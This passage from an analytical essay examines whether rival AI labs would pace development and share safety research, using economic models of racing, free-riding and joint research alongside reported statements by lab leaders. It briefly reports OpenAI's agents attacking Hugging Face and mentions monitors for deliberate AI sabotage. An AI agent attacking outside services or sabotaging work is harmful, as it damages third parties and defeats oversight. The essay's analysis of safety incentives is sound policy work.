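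The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that, after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators and didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Amodei likewise wanted labs to start setting standards together voluntarily, since legislation is slow. But he didn't expect shared interests to bring in every lab. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes a passage in which he called regulation the most effective method because it would also cover companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". In November he followed the essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for such legislation.

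### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Amodei took the word "pacing" from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that employees of several labs had published on July 28. *Pacing the Frontier* says that intense competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the means to control the pace of AI development deliberately. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for doing so, but doesn't yet ask any company to slow down.

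The signers included Amodei and several of his co-founders; Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Of the 1,134 signers listed in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on the first day, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate that this was about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. It also notes that Elon Musk's AI company was missing, although Musk supported Amodei's call in September. The total passed 1,300 within a week.

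The companies' statements are better evidence of what they want than the signatures are, because an employee gives up very little by signing and the signers were asking a government to lead the work. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording. OpenAI added that it hoped to develop the tools with other labs and the open-source community, under the government's leadership. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Since many of these tools don't exist yet, a plan for inventing them would be a research roadmap for one part of AI safety. These statements suggest that at least two leading labs would consider joining one.

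### A model of two rivals

Amodei and the letter's signers believe that competition stops a lab from slowing down alone. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two rival firms that care only about profit would still slow down without government intervention.

In their model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop its AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its progress so far. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g*, which is between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, at a hazard rate λ, and would permanently end both firms' profits.

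A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β. Both firms discount future profits at a higher rate, *r*.

Suppose the firms start level, exactly at the threshold, and the hazard above it is constant. If both race forever, each firm's expected profits are worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) times its current annual profit. If both keep level with the threshold instead, their profits grow more slowly but they face no hazard, and the value is 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)). Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

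λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that firms give up by slowing from speed 1 to speed *g*. Suppose α − β is 0.1, so profits grow by about 10 percent a year when both firms race. If safety advances half as fast as racing firms do (*g* = 0.5), pacing is worth as much as racing at a hazard of 0.05, or roughly a 5 percent chance of disaster a year. If *g* rises to 0.8, the break-even hazard falls to 0.02.

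The table below extends the example, with invented values of 0.2 for α, 0.1 for β, 0.2 for *r* and 0.03 for the hazard.

| | *g* = 0.5 | *g* = 0.8 | *g* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard at which pacing becomes worth as much as racing, (1 − *g*)(α − β) | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Hazard up to which always racing is an equilibrium, (1 − *g*)α | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Value of joint pacing, in years of current profit | 6.7 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
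| Value of joint racing, in years of current profit | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Equilibrium at a hazard of 0.03 | Racing only | Racing or pacing | Pacing only |
| Longest joint pause the firms would accept to let safety catch up | None | 9 months | 18 months |

When *g* is 0.5, both firms prefer to race, even though racing for ten years carries a 26 percent chance of a disaster that would ruin them both. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits. If the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

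### When pacing can last

We can't predict what the firms will do from the two values alone, because neither firm controls both speeds. If the firms are level and one slows down alone, nobody is safer, because its rival now determines the hazard. Pacing is an equilibrium only if neither firm can gain by abandoning it, which depends on how the other would respond.

In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, a firm that falls behind races until it catches up. If a firm breaks away, its rival is therefore close behind almost at once, and the firm can expect no more than the value of joint racing. It has no reason to break away if joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. Given these responses, that is also the condition for pacing to be an equilibrium.

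But always racing is also an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α. Above that level, a firm with a lead would gain by holding back at the threshold for a while, even if its rival always raced. In the example, with *g* at 0.8, each firm would pace if it expected the other to pace and race if it expected the other to race. Axios called the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. But the labs in this column face an easier problem, because a lab that trusts its rival to pace has no incentive to cheat.

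The firms also have to start close enough to the threshold. If their capabilities are already well above it, they lose growth and still face the hazard while they wait for safety to catch up. With *g* at 0.8, the firms in the example would accept a pause of about nine months. If safety took longer to catch up, both would keep racing. Amodei, by comparison, hoped for an extra year or two. The comparison is loose because the example's numbers are invented, but it shows why a lab that agrees safety research is far behind might be less willing to wait for it.

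Each firm must also be able to see what the other is doing. Labs use some models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh added a delay during which a firm's new capabilities stay hidden from its rival. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead that lasts after its rival responds. If the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)α, pacing can last whatever the delay. Otherwise, it can last only if the delay is short enough. In the example with *g* at 0.8, their formula allows a delay of about five and a half years, but only about five months if the hazard is 0.021, just above the cutoff. With any longer delay, both firms would still prefer joint pacing, but neither could count on it, and they would be in something like a prisoner's dilemma.

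### What a roadmap could change

If a roadmap sped up safety research, it would raise *g*. In the example, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 makes pacing possible where the firms would otherwise only race, and makes them willing to pause for up to nine months. A lab that wants to slow down but fears its rivals could therefore gain from joining even if the research gave it no advantage over them. Nobody has measured how much a roadmap would raise *g*, though, and the chipmakers' record doesn't settle it.

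A roadmap might also help labs agree on how far behind safety research is. The firms in the model know exactly where the safety threshold lies, but real labs can disagree about whether their methods are good enough for the next AI system. Common targets, with the unsolved ones marked red, would give them a shared estimate. The targets wouldn't reveal a lab that was secretly racing, however. The chipmakers rewrote their international roadmap every two years, which is far too slow if a five-month lead can break an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the labs to detect secret racing.

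Using AI to build better AI tends to have the opposite effect. If capabilities speed up more than safety research does, *g* falls, and restraint becomes more urgent but harder to sustain. A roadmap would then have to speed up safety research considerably just to keep *g* the same.

Even very fast safety research might not be enough to end the race. If the hazard is constant, both cutoffs fall to zero as *g* approaches 1, so fast enough safety research rules out racing as an equilibrium at any level of hazard. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold. In that case, faster safety research makes racing safer too, because racing firms pull away from the threshold more slowly. Faster research still favours pacing on balance, but racing can remain an equilibrium however close *g* comes to 1. With the profit and discount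 rates in the table, this happens whenever each additional unit of distance (the amount a racing firm covers in a year) adds no more than 0.02 to the hazard.

When the danger grows the further labs race, the worst risks come later, so firms that put more weight on future profits are also more willing to pace themselves. The Los Angeles Times reported in September that OpenAI had put off going public that year while it continued its safety work. The delay may have spared it some pressure for quick results.

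Fudenberg and Koh treat *g* as given, so the firms in their model don't decide whether to fund safety research. Both would benefit if *g* rose, whoever paid for it, so each would be tempted to free-ride on the other.

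## The case that each lab would leave the work to others

Safety research that lowered the risk of a disaster would benefit every lab, including those that contributed nothing. A sceptic of shared planning can therefore accept that all the labs fear the same accidents and still expect each to wait for someone else to fund the work of preventing them.

### A project that no lab pays for

Suppose three labs would each lose $1 trillion in an AI disaster. A $2 billion research project would cut the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and every lab could use the results. The project is worth $1 billion to each lab, or $3 billion to all three. A lab that paid for it alone would lose $1 billion, while its rivals would gain $1 billion each. So no lab pays, and together they miss a net gain of $1 billion.

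The economist Mancur Olson (2008) explains in *Collective Action* how free-riding can stop a group from serving its common interest. But a member with enough at stake will pay for everyone. For example, if shared research costs two-thirds of its total benefit, a lab that receives more than two-thirds of that benefit will pay for the research alone.

| Labs and their stakes | Worth to the largest lab | Worth to all the labs | Would one lab pay $2 billion alone? |
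|---|---|---|---|
| One lab with $3 trillion | $3 billion | $3 billion | Yes |
| Two labs with $1.5 trillion each | $1.5 billion | $3 billion | No |
| Three labs with $1 trillion each | $1 billion | $3 billion | No |
| Six labs with $1 trillion each | $1 billion | $6 billion | No |
| Ten labs with $300 billion each | $300 million | $3 billion | No |
| One lab with $2.2 trillion, two with $400 billion each | $2.2 billion | $3 billion | Yes, the largest |

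When one lab has $2.2 trillion at stake, it gains only $200 million after paying for the project, while each small lab gains $400 million without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small". Increasing the number of labs from three to six, with the same individual stakes, doubles the project's value to the industry but gives no lab more reason to pay for it.

Labs that free-ride usually still do some research, but too little. Suppose the first $300 million of the project achieved 0.04 points of the reduction, which is worth $400 million to a single lab. One lab would pay for that part by itself. Spending the remaining $1.7 billion would be worth $1.8 billion to the three labs together but only $600 million to any one of them, so no lab would spend it alone. The sceptic's argument is therefore compatible with labs already paying for some safety research.

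### Why small groups do better

Three labs can also bargain. Each could offer to pay a third of the $2 billion if the other two did the same, and each would then gain $333 million. Olson expected two large firms with a common interest to keep bargaining until they reached the best joint result, since each could see how the other's choice affected its profits. In a group of ten equal members, each gets only a tenth of the benefit of anything it does for the group, and in a very large group nobody notices whether one member has contributed.

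Olson's theory suggests that the leading AI labs are few enough to cooperate, as long as they have time to bargain. But one lab could still refuse to pay its share. If a project cost $1.5 billion, two labs that each valued it at $1 billion could split the cost and still gain $250 million each. A third lab would then have good reason to doubt their threat to cancel the project unless it paid too.

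The temptation to wait also depends on the type of work. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, an Oxford-led paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies a standard classification of public goods to AI safety. A "single best-shot" good needs only one success. If one lab found a way to prove mathematically that a model would behave as specified, all the others could adopt it, so each has an incentive to let another lab take the risk of failure. With a "weakest link" good, such as isolating AI agents, everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. No lab can isolate its rivals' agents, so a careless lab can't leave that job to others, but careful labs may see little point in their own efforts if one lab refuses. "Aggregate" goods, such as common testing standards, need contributions from many participants, and each may be tempted to do a little less than its share.

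The example also considers only the labs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many of AI's potential harms would fall on third parties, which weakens companies' incentives to invest in research that reduces those harms. If the disaster would cost the rest of the world $20 trillion, the project would be worth another $20 billion to everyone else, but a lab that cared only about its own profits would ignore that benefit.

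Part of the benefit also goes to a lab's customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a lab that supplies an AI model to several competing companies, which build products on it. The lab may invest less in safety than would maximise the whole industry's profits, because its customers don't pay it for all the value that safety creates. Competition generally pushes those customers to invest more than the profit-maximising amount for the industry.

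### Rivals who plan research together

Even labs that bargained successfully wouldn't necessarily do more research. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out when cooperation would lead two competing firms to do more. In their model, the firms first decide how much research to do, either separately or jointly to maximise their combined profits. They then decide how much to produce, and they always compete at this stage.

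A firm that does an amount *x* of research lowers its own cost of making each unit by *x* and its rival's by β*x*. The spillover β ranges from 0, when the rival learns nothing, to 1, when the rival benefits as much as the firm that did the research. At 0.5, the rival gets half as much as that firm, or a third of the total benefit. Research costs γ*x*²/2, so each improvement costs more than the one before.

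Let *m* be the demand margin, the gap between the highest price any buyer would pay and the original cost of making a unit, and let *b* be the slope of the demand line. If a firm does *x* of research and its rival does *y*, the firm will produce

[*m* + (2 − β)*x* + (2β − 1)*y*] / 3*b*

units. Its profit before research costs is *b* times the square of that number.

The rival's research, *y*, affects the firm in two ways. Spillover lowers the firm's own costs, but the research also lowers the rival's costs, which lets the rival take some of the firm's sales. In this model, a firm's output responds twice as strongly to its own costs as to its rival's, so the net effect is 2β − 1. Each firm's research therefore raises the other's profit when β is above ½, lowers it when β is below ½, and has no effect on it when β is exactly ½.

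A firm that chooses its research separately ignores this effect and gives research a weight of 2 − β. Firms that choose jointly add the effect on the other firm, so the weight becomes (2 − β) + (2β − 1), or 1 + β. The most profitable amounts of research per firm are:

- separately, *x* = *m*(2 − β) / [4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- jointly, *x* = *m*(1 + β) / [4.5*b*γ − (1 + β)²]

Joint planning increases research if 1 + β is greater than 2 − β, that is, if β exceeds ½. The table shows results for a demand margin of 100, a slope of 1 and a research cost parameter γ of 2.

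| | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research per firm, chosen separately | 26.3 | 22.2 | 15.9 |
| Research per firm, chosen jointly | 15.9 | 22.2 | 35.3 |
| Profit per firm, research chosen separately | 1,231 | 1,481 | 1,631 |
| Profit per firm, research chosen jointly | 1,323 | 1,481 | 1,855 |

The firms make more money by cooperating at spillover levels of both 0.2 and 0.9. When spillover is low, much of the research serves to take sales from the other firm, so both save money by agreeing to do less of it. When spillover is high, each firm free-rides on the other's research unless they cooperate, so both gain by agreeing to do more. An outsider therefore can't tell from rivals' wish to plan research together whether more research will follow. SEMATECH's members may well have spent less after joining, although this model leaves out any savings from ending duplicated work.

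The higher profits also depend on both firms keeping the agreement. If β is 0.9 and one firm does the agreed 35.3 units of research, the same formulas show that the other earns the most by cutting its own research to 18.1 units, which raises its profit from 1,855 to 2,110. The firm that kept the agreement earns 1,367, less than it would have earned with no agreement. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin assumed that the firms choose their research together, but any member of a voluntary roadmap can later do less than it agreed to.

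### Whether the result applies to safety

In a 1990 correction to the article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin expected the spillover rate β to be higher for general, precompetitive research than for work on a specific product. They also expected members of a research agreement to learn more from one another than outsiders do. Published safety methods probably have a high β by this reasoning, since any lab can read the paper. Labs working separately would then do relatively little research, and joint planning would increase it.

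In later theory, the answer also depends on how intensely firms compete. *Research Joint Ventures* (2022) models firms that choose which projects to pursue. If they compete mildly, a joint venture makes innovation more likely whatever the spillover. If competition is moderate or intense, a joint venture does this only if the spillover is large enough relative to the competition. AI labs compete intensely, so a moderate spillover might not be enough.

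D'Aspremont and Jacquemin called their own analysis "very partial", and two of its omissions matter most for AI safety. First, research in their model lowers production costs, whereas a safety method may raise a lab's costs, for instance by running a second AI model to monitor the first. Second, their model has no shared hazard. A firm always loses some sales when a rival cuts its production costs, but it gains when a rival makes its AI less likely to cause a disaster. If that gain outweighs any business the rival wins by being safer, labs working separately would do too little safety research even without spillovers, and the threshold of ½ wouldn't apply. The original result fits better for work such as making an AI model more reliable for paying customers.

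### Early models of an AI race

Another group of models adds the shared hazard but leaves out the choice of how much research to do for others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes an early one. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. It succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

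How much the teams mind losing also matters. Their "enmity" *e* is 0 if they don't care who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses

*s* = µ / (*en*),

up to a maximum of 1. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity removes the danger completely for two teams and cuts it to 60 percent for five.

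Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about rivals could make the race more dangerous. When two teams with µ and *e* equal to 1 know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader who sees a close rival gives up safety to stay ahead. This counts against a roadmap whose forecasts would help labs judge how close their rivals are. But real labs already learn a good deal about one another from their products, and planning together might also reduce enmity. The model can't show which effect would be larger.

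In newer models, competition also draws effort away from safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) show in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed. If the market is large enough, firms race even though they can expect winning to leave them worse off.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that shared danger does not restrain any lab if a catastrophe would hurt them all equally, whichever one caused it. Each lab would then expect the same loss from a catastrophe whether it led or followed, so the fear of being second would determine its choice.

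### Gan's model of labs that race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) tried to estimate how much faster labs would go if each chose its own speed than if they chose together. The model covers a "takeoff" period, from AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a share of its computing power to spend on capability research and keeps that share throughout. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, which steadily lowers the danger, and the rest goes to customers.

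A lab that spends more on capability research finishes sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize. But a disaster at any lab ends every lab's chance of winning. A lab that speeds up therefore puts every lab's future profits at risk but considers only the risk to its own. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

Gan then asks how much safety a month of delay must buy before a lab will accept it. For a lab in a race, the delay has to lower the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up over the period) by at least

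*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent, and 7.5 points of that come from the contest. Under a common rule that binds all the labs to the same research share, no lab gains or loses a lead and the industry takes the whole hazard into account, so the hurdle falls to *r*, or 0.25 percent.

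| | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The contest for leadership seems to account for most of the gap between racing and the common rule. If speed no longer helped a lab win, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent, even if each lab still ignored the harm to others. If each lab instead counted all the harm from its own research but still competed to lead, the chance would fall only to 33 percent. Competing for leadership and ignoring the harm to others multiply each other's effects, so no single figure can show how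 much each contributes.

These numbers are scenario assumptions, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and set κ to match that share. The 69 months is therefore a result of the model, but the 18-month race is an input. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, and the contest explains less than half of the gap on average. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed pace.

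### What one lab can do alone

In Gan's baseline, if one lab alone slows to the common rule's pace, it achieves only 27 percent of the rule's safety gain. Its two rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. The lab that slows gives up most of its chance at the prize for a benefit it shares with its rivals. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't last, because each would gain by speeding up again. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't limit each lab's speed, so Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race.

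Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion than Gan, partly because the firms in their model can react to each other. The labs in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't punish a rival that speeds up.

Publishing capability findings would have a much larger effect in Gan's model. If every lab shared each discovery immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up everyone equally. The labs would then slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, without any rule requiring it. In practice, labs would delay publication or keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published. A safety roadmap wouldn't have this effect, since it would list unsolved safety problems and leave each lab's capability research secret.

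A roadmap would more likely make safety research more productive. If each month of safety research produced 25 percent more knowledge and labs kept their original speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But labs that felt safer would race harder, raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent. About a quarter of the improvement would be lost.

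Gan's model fixes how much safety research each lab does, so it can't show whether labs would free-ride on one another's research. It is better evidence that a lab can't improve safety much by slowing down alone.

### Signing is cheap

Free-riding is a weak reason for a lab to refuse to join a roadmap, because the roadmap itself costs little. The chipmakers' entire roadmap effort cost about $1 million a year. In the three-lab example, each lab would gain $333 million if they split the cost of the $2 billion project equally. A lab that spent $1 million to take part would come out ahead if its membership raised the chance of that deal by more than 0.3 percentage points. This calculation leaves out anything the lab might lose by disclosing information.

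A shared roadmap does not oblige any lab to do the research, so a lab can help write the list of problems, sign it, and leave the expensive ones to its rivals. Because signing requires so little of a lab, it is also weak evidence that the lab intends to contribute.

A roadmap could make the problem worse. Blomquist and colleagues warn that treating AI safety as a public good might discourage private investment, because companies would have to pay for advances and then share them. A lab about to start work on a monitor might put it off if the roadmap showed that a competitor was already building one. The delay would prevent duplication if the competitor succeeded, but if the competitor was also hoping to cut back, nobody would build the monitor.

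### Making free-riders visible

Supporters of a roadmap can reply that a public list of gaps would make free-riding visible. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes the related argument that, in joint research, public information about shared investments can stabilise labs' expectations about who is working on what. This fits Olson's account of small groups, whose members can bargain because they notice one another's contributions. If an important problem stayed on the list for years while three rich companies all said safety was a priority, journalists, employees and governments could ask why.

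But a list of gaps doesn't show who is responsible for them. The chipmakers' roadmap marked shrinking the memory cell in red for years because nobody knew how to do it, and an AI safety problem that every lab neglected would look the same. To tell the two cases apart, readers would need to know which lab had promised to work on each problem and how many people it had assigned. Blomquist and colleagues discuss "safety-washing", in which developers describe capability advances in the language of safety, and a lab could still exaggerate its share by counting such work.

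Labs must also be able to detect cheating soon enough to deter it. Suppose the three labs agree to pay for a similar $2 billion project every year, and one only pretends to contribute, leaving the other two to finish the work. It saves $667 million a year. When the others find out, they stop cooperating, and it loses the $333 million a year that it would have gained as an honest member. Each year of undetected cheating therefore offsets the loss from two years without cooperation. If the labs revised their roadmap every two years, as the chipmakers did, a lab exposed by the next edition would have to miss four years of cooperation to cancel its gain from cheating. In Gan's scenario, the race lasts 18 months, so it would end before that edition appeared.

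A roadmap that was updated often and named who was doing what would be a better check, but labs would have more reason to avoid it. Olson's other remedy is a "selective incentive", a reward or penalty that depends on whether a member has contributed. SEMATECH's members, for example, had the right to buy new equipment months before other companies.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that AI safety research has large spillovers and high upfront costs, so the market will probably supply too little of it. Governments could in effect force labs into a joint venture on safety research by requiring them to insure themselves through a mutual company that the labs owned. All the labs would then pay for the work on the roadmap, which the roadmap alone can't make them do.

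## The case for competing on safety

Free-riding is a problem because a lab that pays for safety research gets only part of the benefit. But the lab may also gain customers, recruits and a good reputation, which its rivals can't share. Dario Amodei believes these private rewards are strong enough to raise standards across the industry. He calls this the "race to the top", in which one lab's good safety practice pushes its rivals to match it.

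### How the race to the top works

Amodei sets out the theory in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A careful lab publishes its safety methods, and other companies adopt them. Its practices attract talented staff, which gives competitors a reason to copy those practices. It also publishes detailed analyses of the risks, so the public can oversee the industry better.

Amodei's main example is hiring. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. When candidates accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few candidates do so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure.

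thezvi likes the idea but worries that some candidates name a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. The race to the top could still work for a while, since a company that improves its safety for a mistaken reason has still improved it. But the company would have less reason to keep paying once it saw no effect on hiring.

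Amodei admits that the race to the top has a drawback. A lab can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards when it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds that the strategy still works for a lab that isn't leading, but less powerfully. thezvi takes this as a reason not to lead, because a lab that races to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) pushes its rivals to do the same.

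### What rivals have copied

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a pledge not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Amodei hoped the policy would pressure competitors to make similar commitments, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later issued similar policies. In September 2026 Altman quickly matched Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

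In both cases rivals followed Anthropic, but OpenAI had other reasons to act in September. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and an Anthropic researcher's resignation had just put AI safety in the news. The copying also fell short of what was announced. thezvi writes that neither lab has given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

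Restraint has spread less easily. In the summer of 2022 Amodei held back the first version of Claude for more safety testing, partly to avoid setting off a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT and the race began anyway. TIME estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. This is an imperfect test, because rivals can only match restraint they know about. Still, labs copied the practices that required fairly little sacrifice, but not this very expensive one. Joining a roadmap also requires little sacrifice, so if one leading lab joined and recruits or customers approved, the others would probably follow.

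### Two opposite effects

The race to the top gives a lab one reason to join a shared roadmap and another to stay out.

A lab that sells its models partly on their safety profits from being ahead of its rivals on safety. Helping to write a shared roadmap would show those rivals which problems the lab thinks are worth solving, what a good result looks like and roughly how far anyone has got, so they could catch up sooner.

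If the lab mainly wants others to copy its methods, a shared roadmap would spread them much faster than job candidates can. The lab also wouldn't have to lead on capability to spread them this way, which would ease the tension that Amodei describes. Even a lab that cared only about profit might want to help write the roadmap. Suppose it has already built a test for hidden sabotage, and the roadmap adopts that test as its target. Every other lab would then have to measure itself on a test that the first lab's models already pass. The other labs would presumably argue for tests that suited them instead.

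Anthropic sells to businesses that want dependable models, and its stated strategy is for competitors to adopt its safety practices.

### What a safety lead is worth

A hypothetical lab earns an extra $2 billion a year in profit from its reputation for safety, and its rivals need 12 months to catch up. If joining a shared roadmap cut that to six months, the lab would lose $1 billion in profit.

But the lab saves some research costs. Suppose it would spend $1.5 billion on safety research during the year, and planning with its rivals saves it a fifth of that, or $300 million, by not repeating their work. It is still $700 million worse off. Suppose also that the lab has two rivals, which save the same amount on research and divide the leader's lost profit equally.

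| Gain or loss from a roadmap, in $ million | Leader on safety | Each of two rivals | All three labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from the safety lead | −1,000 | +500 | 0 |
| Research costs saved | +300 | +300 | +900 |
| **Total from sales and research** | **−700** | **+800** | **+900** |
| Lower risk of a disaster | +1,000 | +1,000 | +3,000 |
| **Total including disaster risk** | **+300** | **+1,800** | **+3,900** |

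If only sales and research mattered, the leading lab should refuse to join, even though the three labs together would gain $900 million if it did. Its rivals could afford to pay it $700 million to join, but a roadmap like the chipmakers' has no funds and no way to arrange such a payment.

The fourth row shows a hypothetical case in which the leader's participation would cut the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and a disaster would cost each lab $1 trillion. That reduction in risk is worth $1 billion to each lab, which is enough to make the leader join. If the rivals would achieve most of the reduction without the leader, its participation adds less, and it should again stay out.

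The result depends most on how much the roadmap shortens the lead. A list of unsolved problems might give away very little, and the chipmakers kept their designs and yields out of their roadmap. If the roadmap let rivals catch up only one month sooner, joining would cost the leader about $167 million, less than the $300 million it would save on research. The leader would break even if rivals caught up 1.8 months sooner. The example leaves out the value of any capability secrets a lab might reveal.

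### Safety that buyers notice

Customers can judge some kinds of safety for themselves. A bank that lets an AI agent handle payments will soon find out if the agent makes mistakes, if a fraudster can trick it, or if it fails to keep the records that regulators require. If a more reliable agent saves the bank $2 million a year, the bank will pay up to $2 million more a year for it.

Protection against rare disasters is much harder to sell. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an AI disaster that would cost this bank $500 million. Removing that danger would be worth $500,000 a year to the bank. But the bank can't remove it by choosing a careful lab, because a different lab could cause the disaster, and no lab will change its research because of one bank. So the bank has almost no financial reason to pay for this protection, even if its managers worry about the danger.

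A lab that sells safety should be most willing to share its plans for preventing disasters, since sharing them would lose it few sales. It would rather keep its work on reliability to itself. Its rivals would like to share both, because they have less of a lead to protect. A roadmap limited to preventing disasters would be easier for the leading lab to sign, but this is the work each lab is most tempted to leave to the others.

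Customers who pay for reliability also pay for some disaster prevention, because the two kinds of safety overlap. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's view that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. For example, a monitor that catches deliberate sabotage will probably catch some ordinary errors too.

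But preventing disasters can make a product worse. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, reproduced in full in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block many legitimate requests, and that competitors sometimes win business by advertising more permissive models. He said that Anthropic had models of its Mythos class in February 2026 but withheld them from general release until June while it built safeguards against hacking. He thought the company had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead.

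Amodei was defending his company and had reason to stress these costs. thezvi agrees that they were substantial, but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several of the cases Amodei listed. If his account is right, Anthropic would have good reason to put a more accurate biology filter on a shared roadmap. It would annoy fewer biologists, and rivals that adopted the filter would lose some of their advantage from being less strict.

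### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's IPO prospectus, published on October 26, 2026, warned under "risk factors" that failing to manage AI safety could damage the company's brand and financial results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning that the company might have to withdraw or retrain models "at significant expense" if it discovered dangerous abilities after release. Both risks give Anthropic a commercial reason to invest in safety.

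Anthropic also warned that its public positions on safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow some offensive uses of its models.

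Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the section dwells on what might go wrong. Even so, Anthropic's warning that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures is in tension with the race to the top. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company also told investors an incident at any frontier lab could harm its business, even if its own models were not involved. A company that believed both statements would have good reason to help its rivals become safer by some means other than a race to the top.

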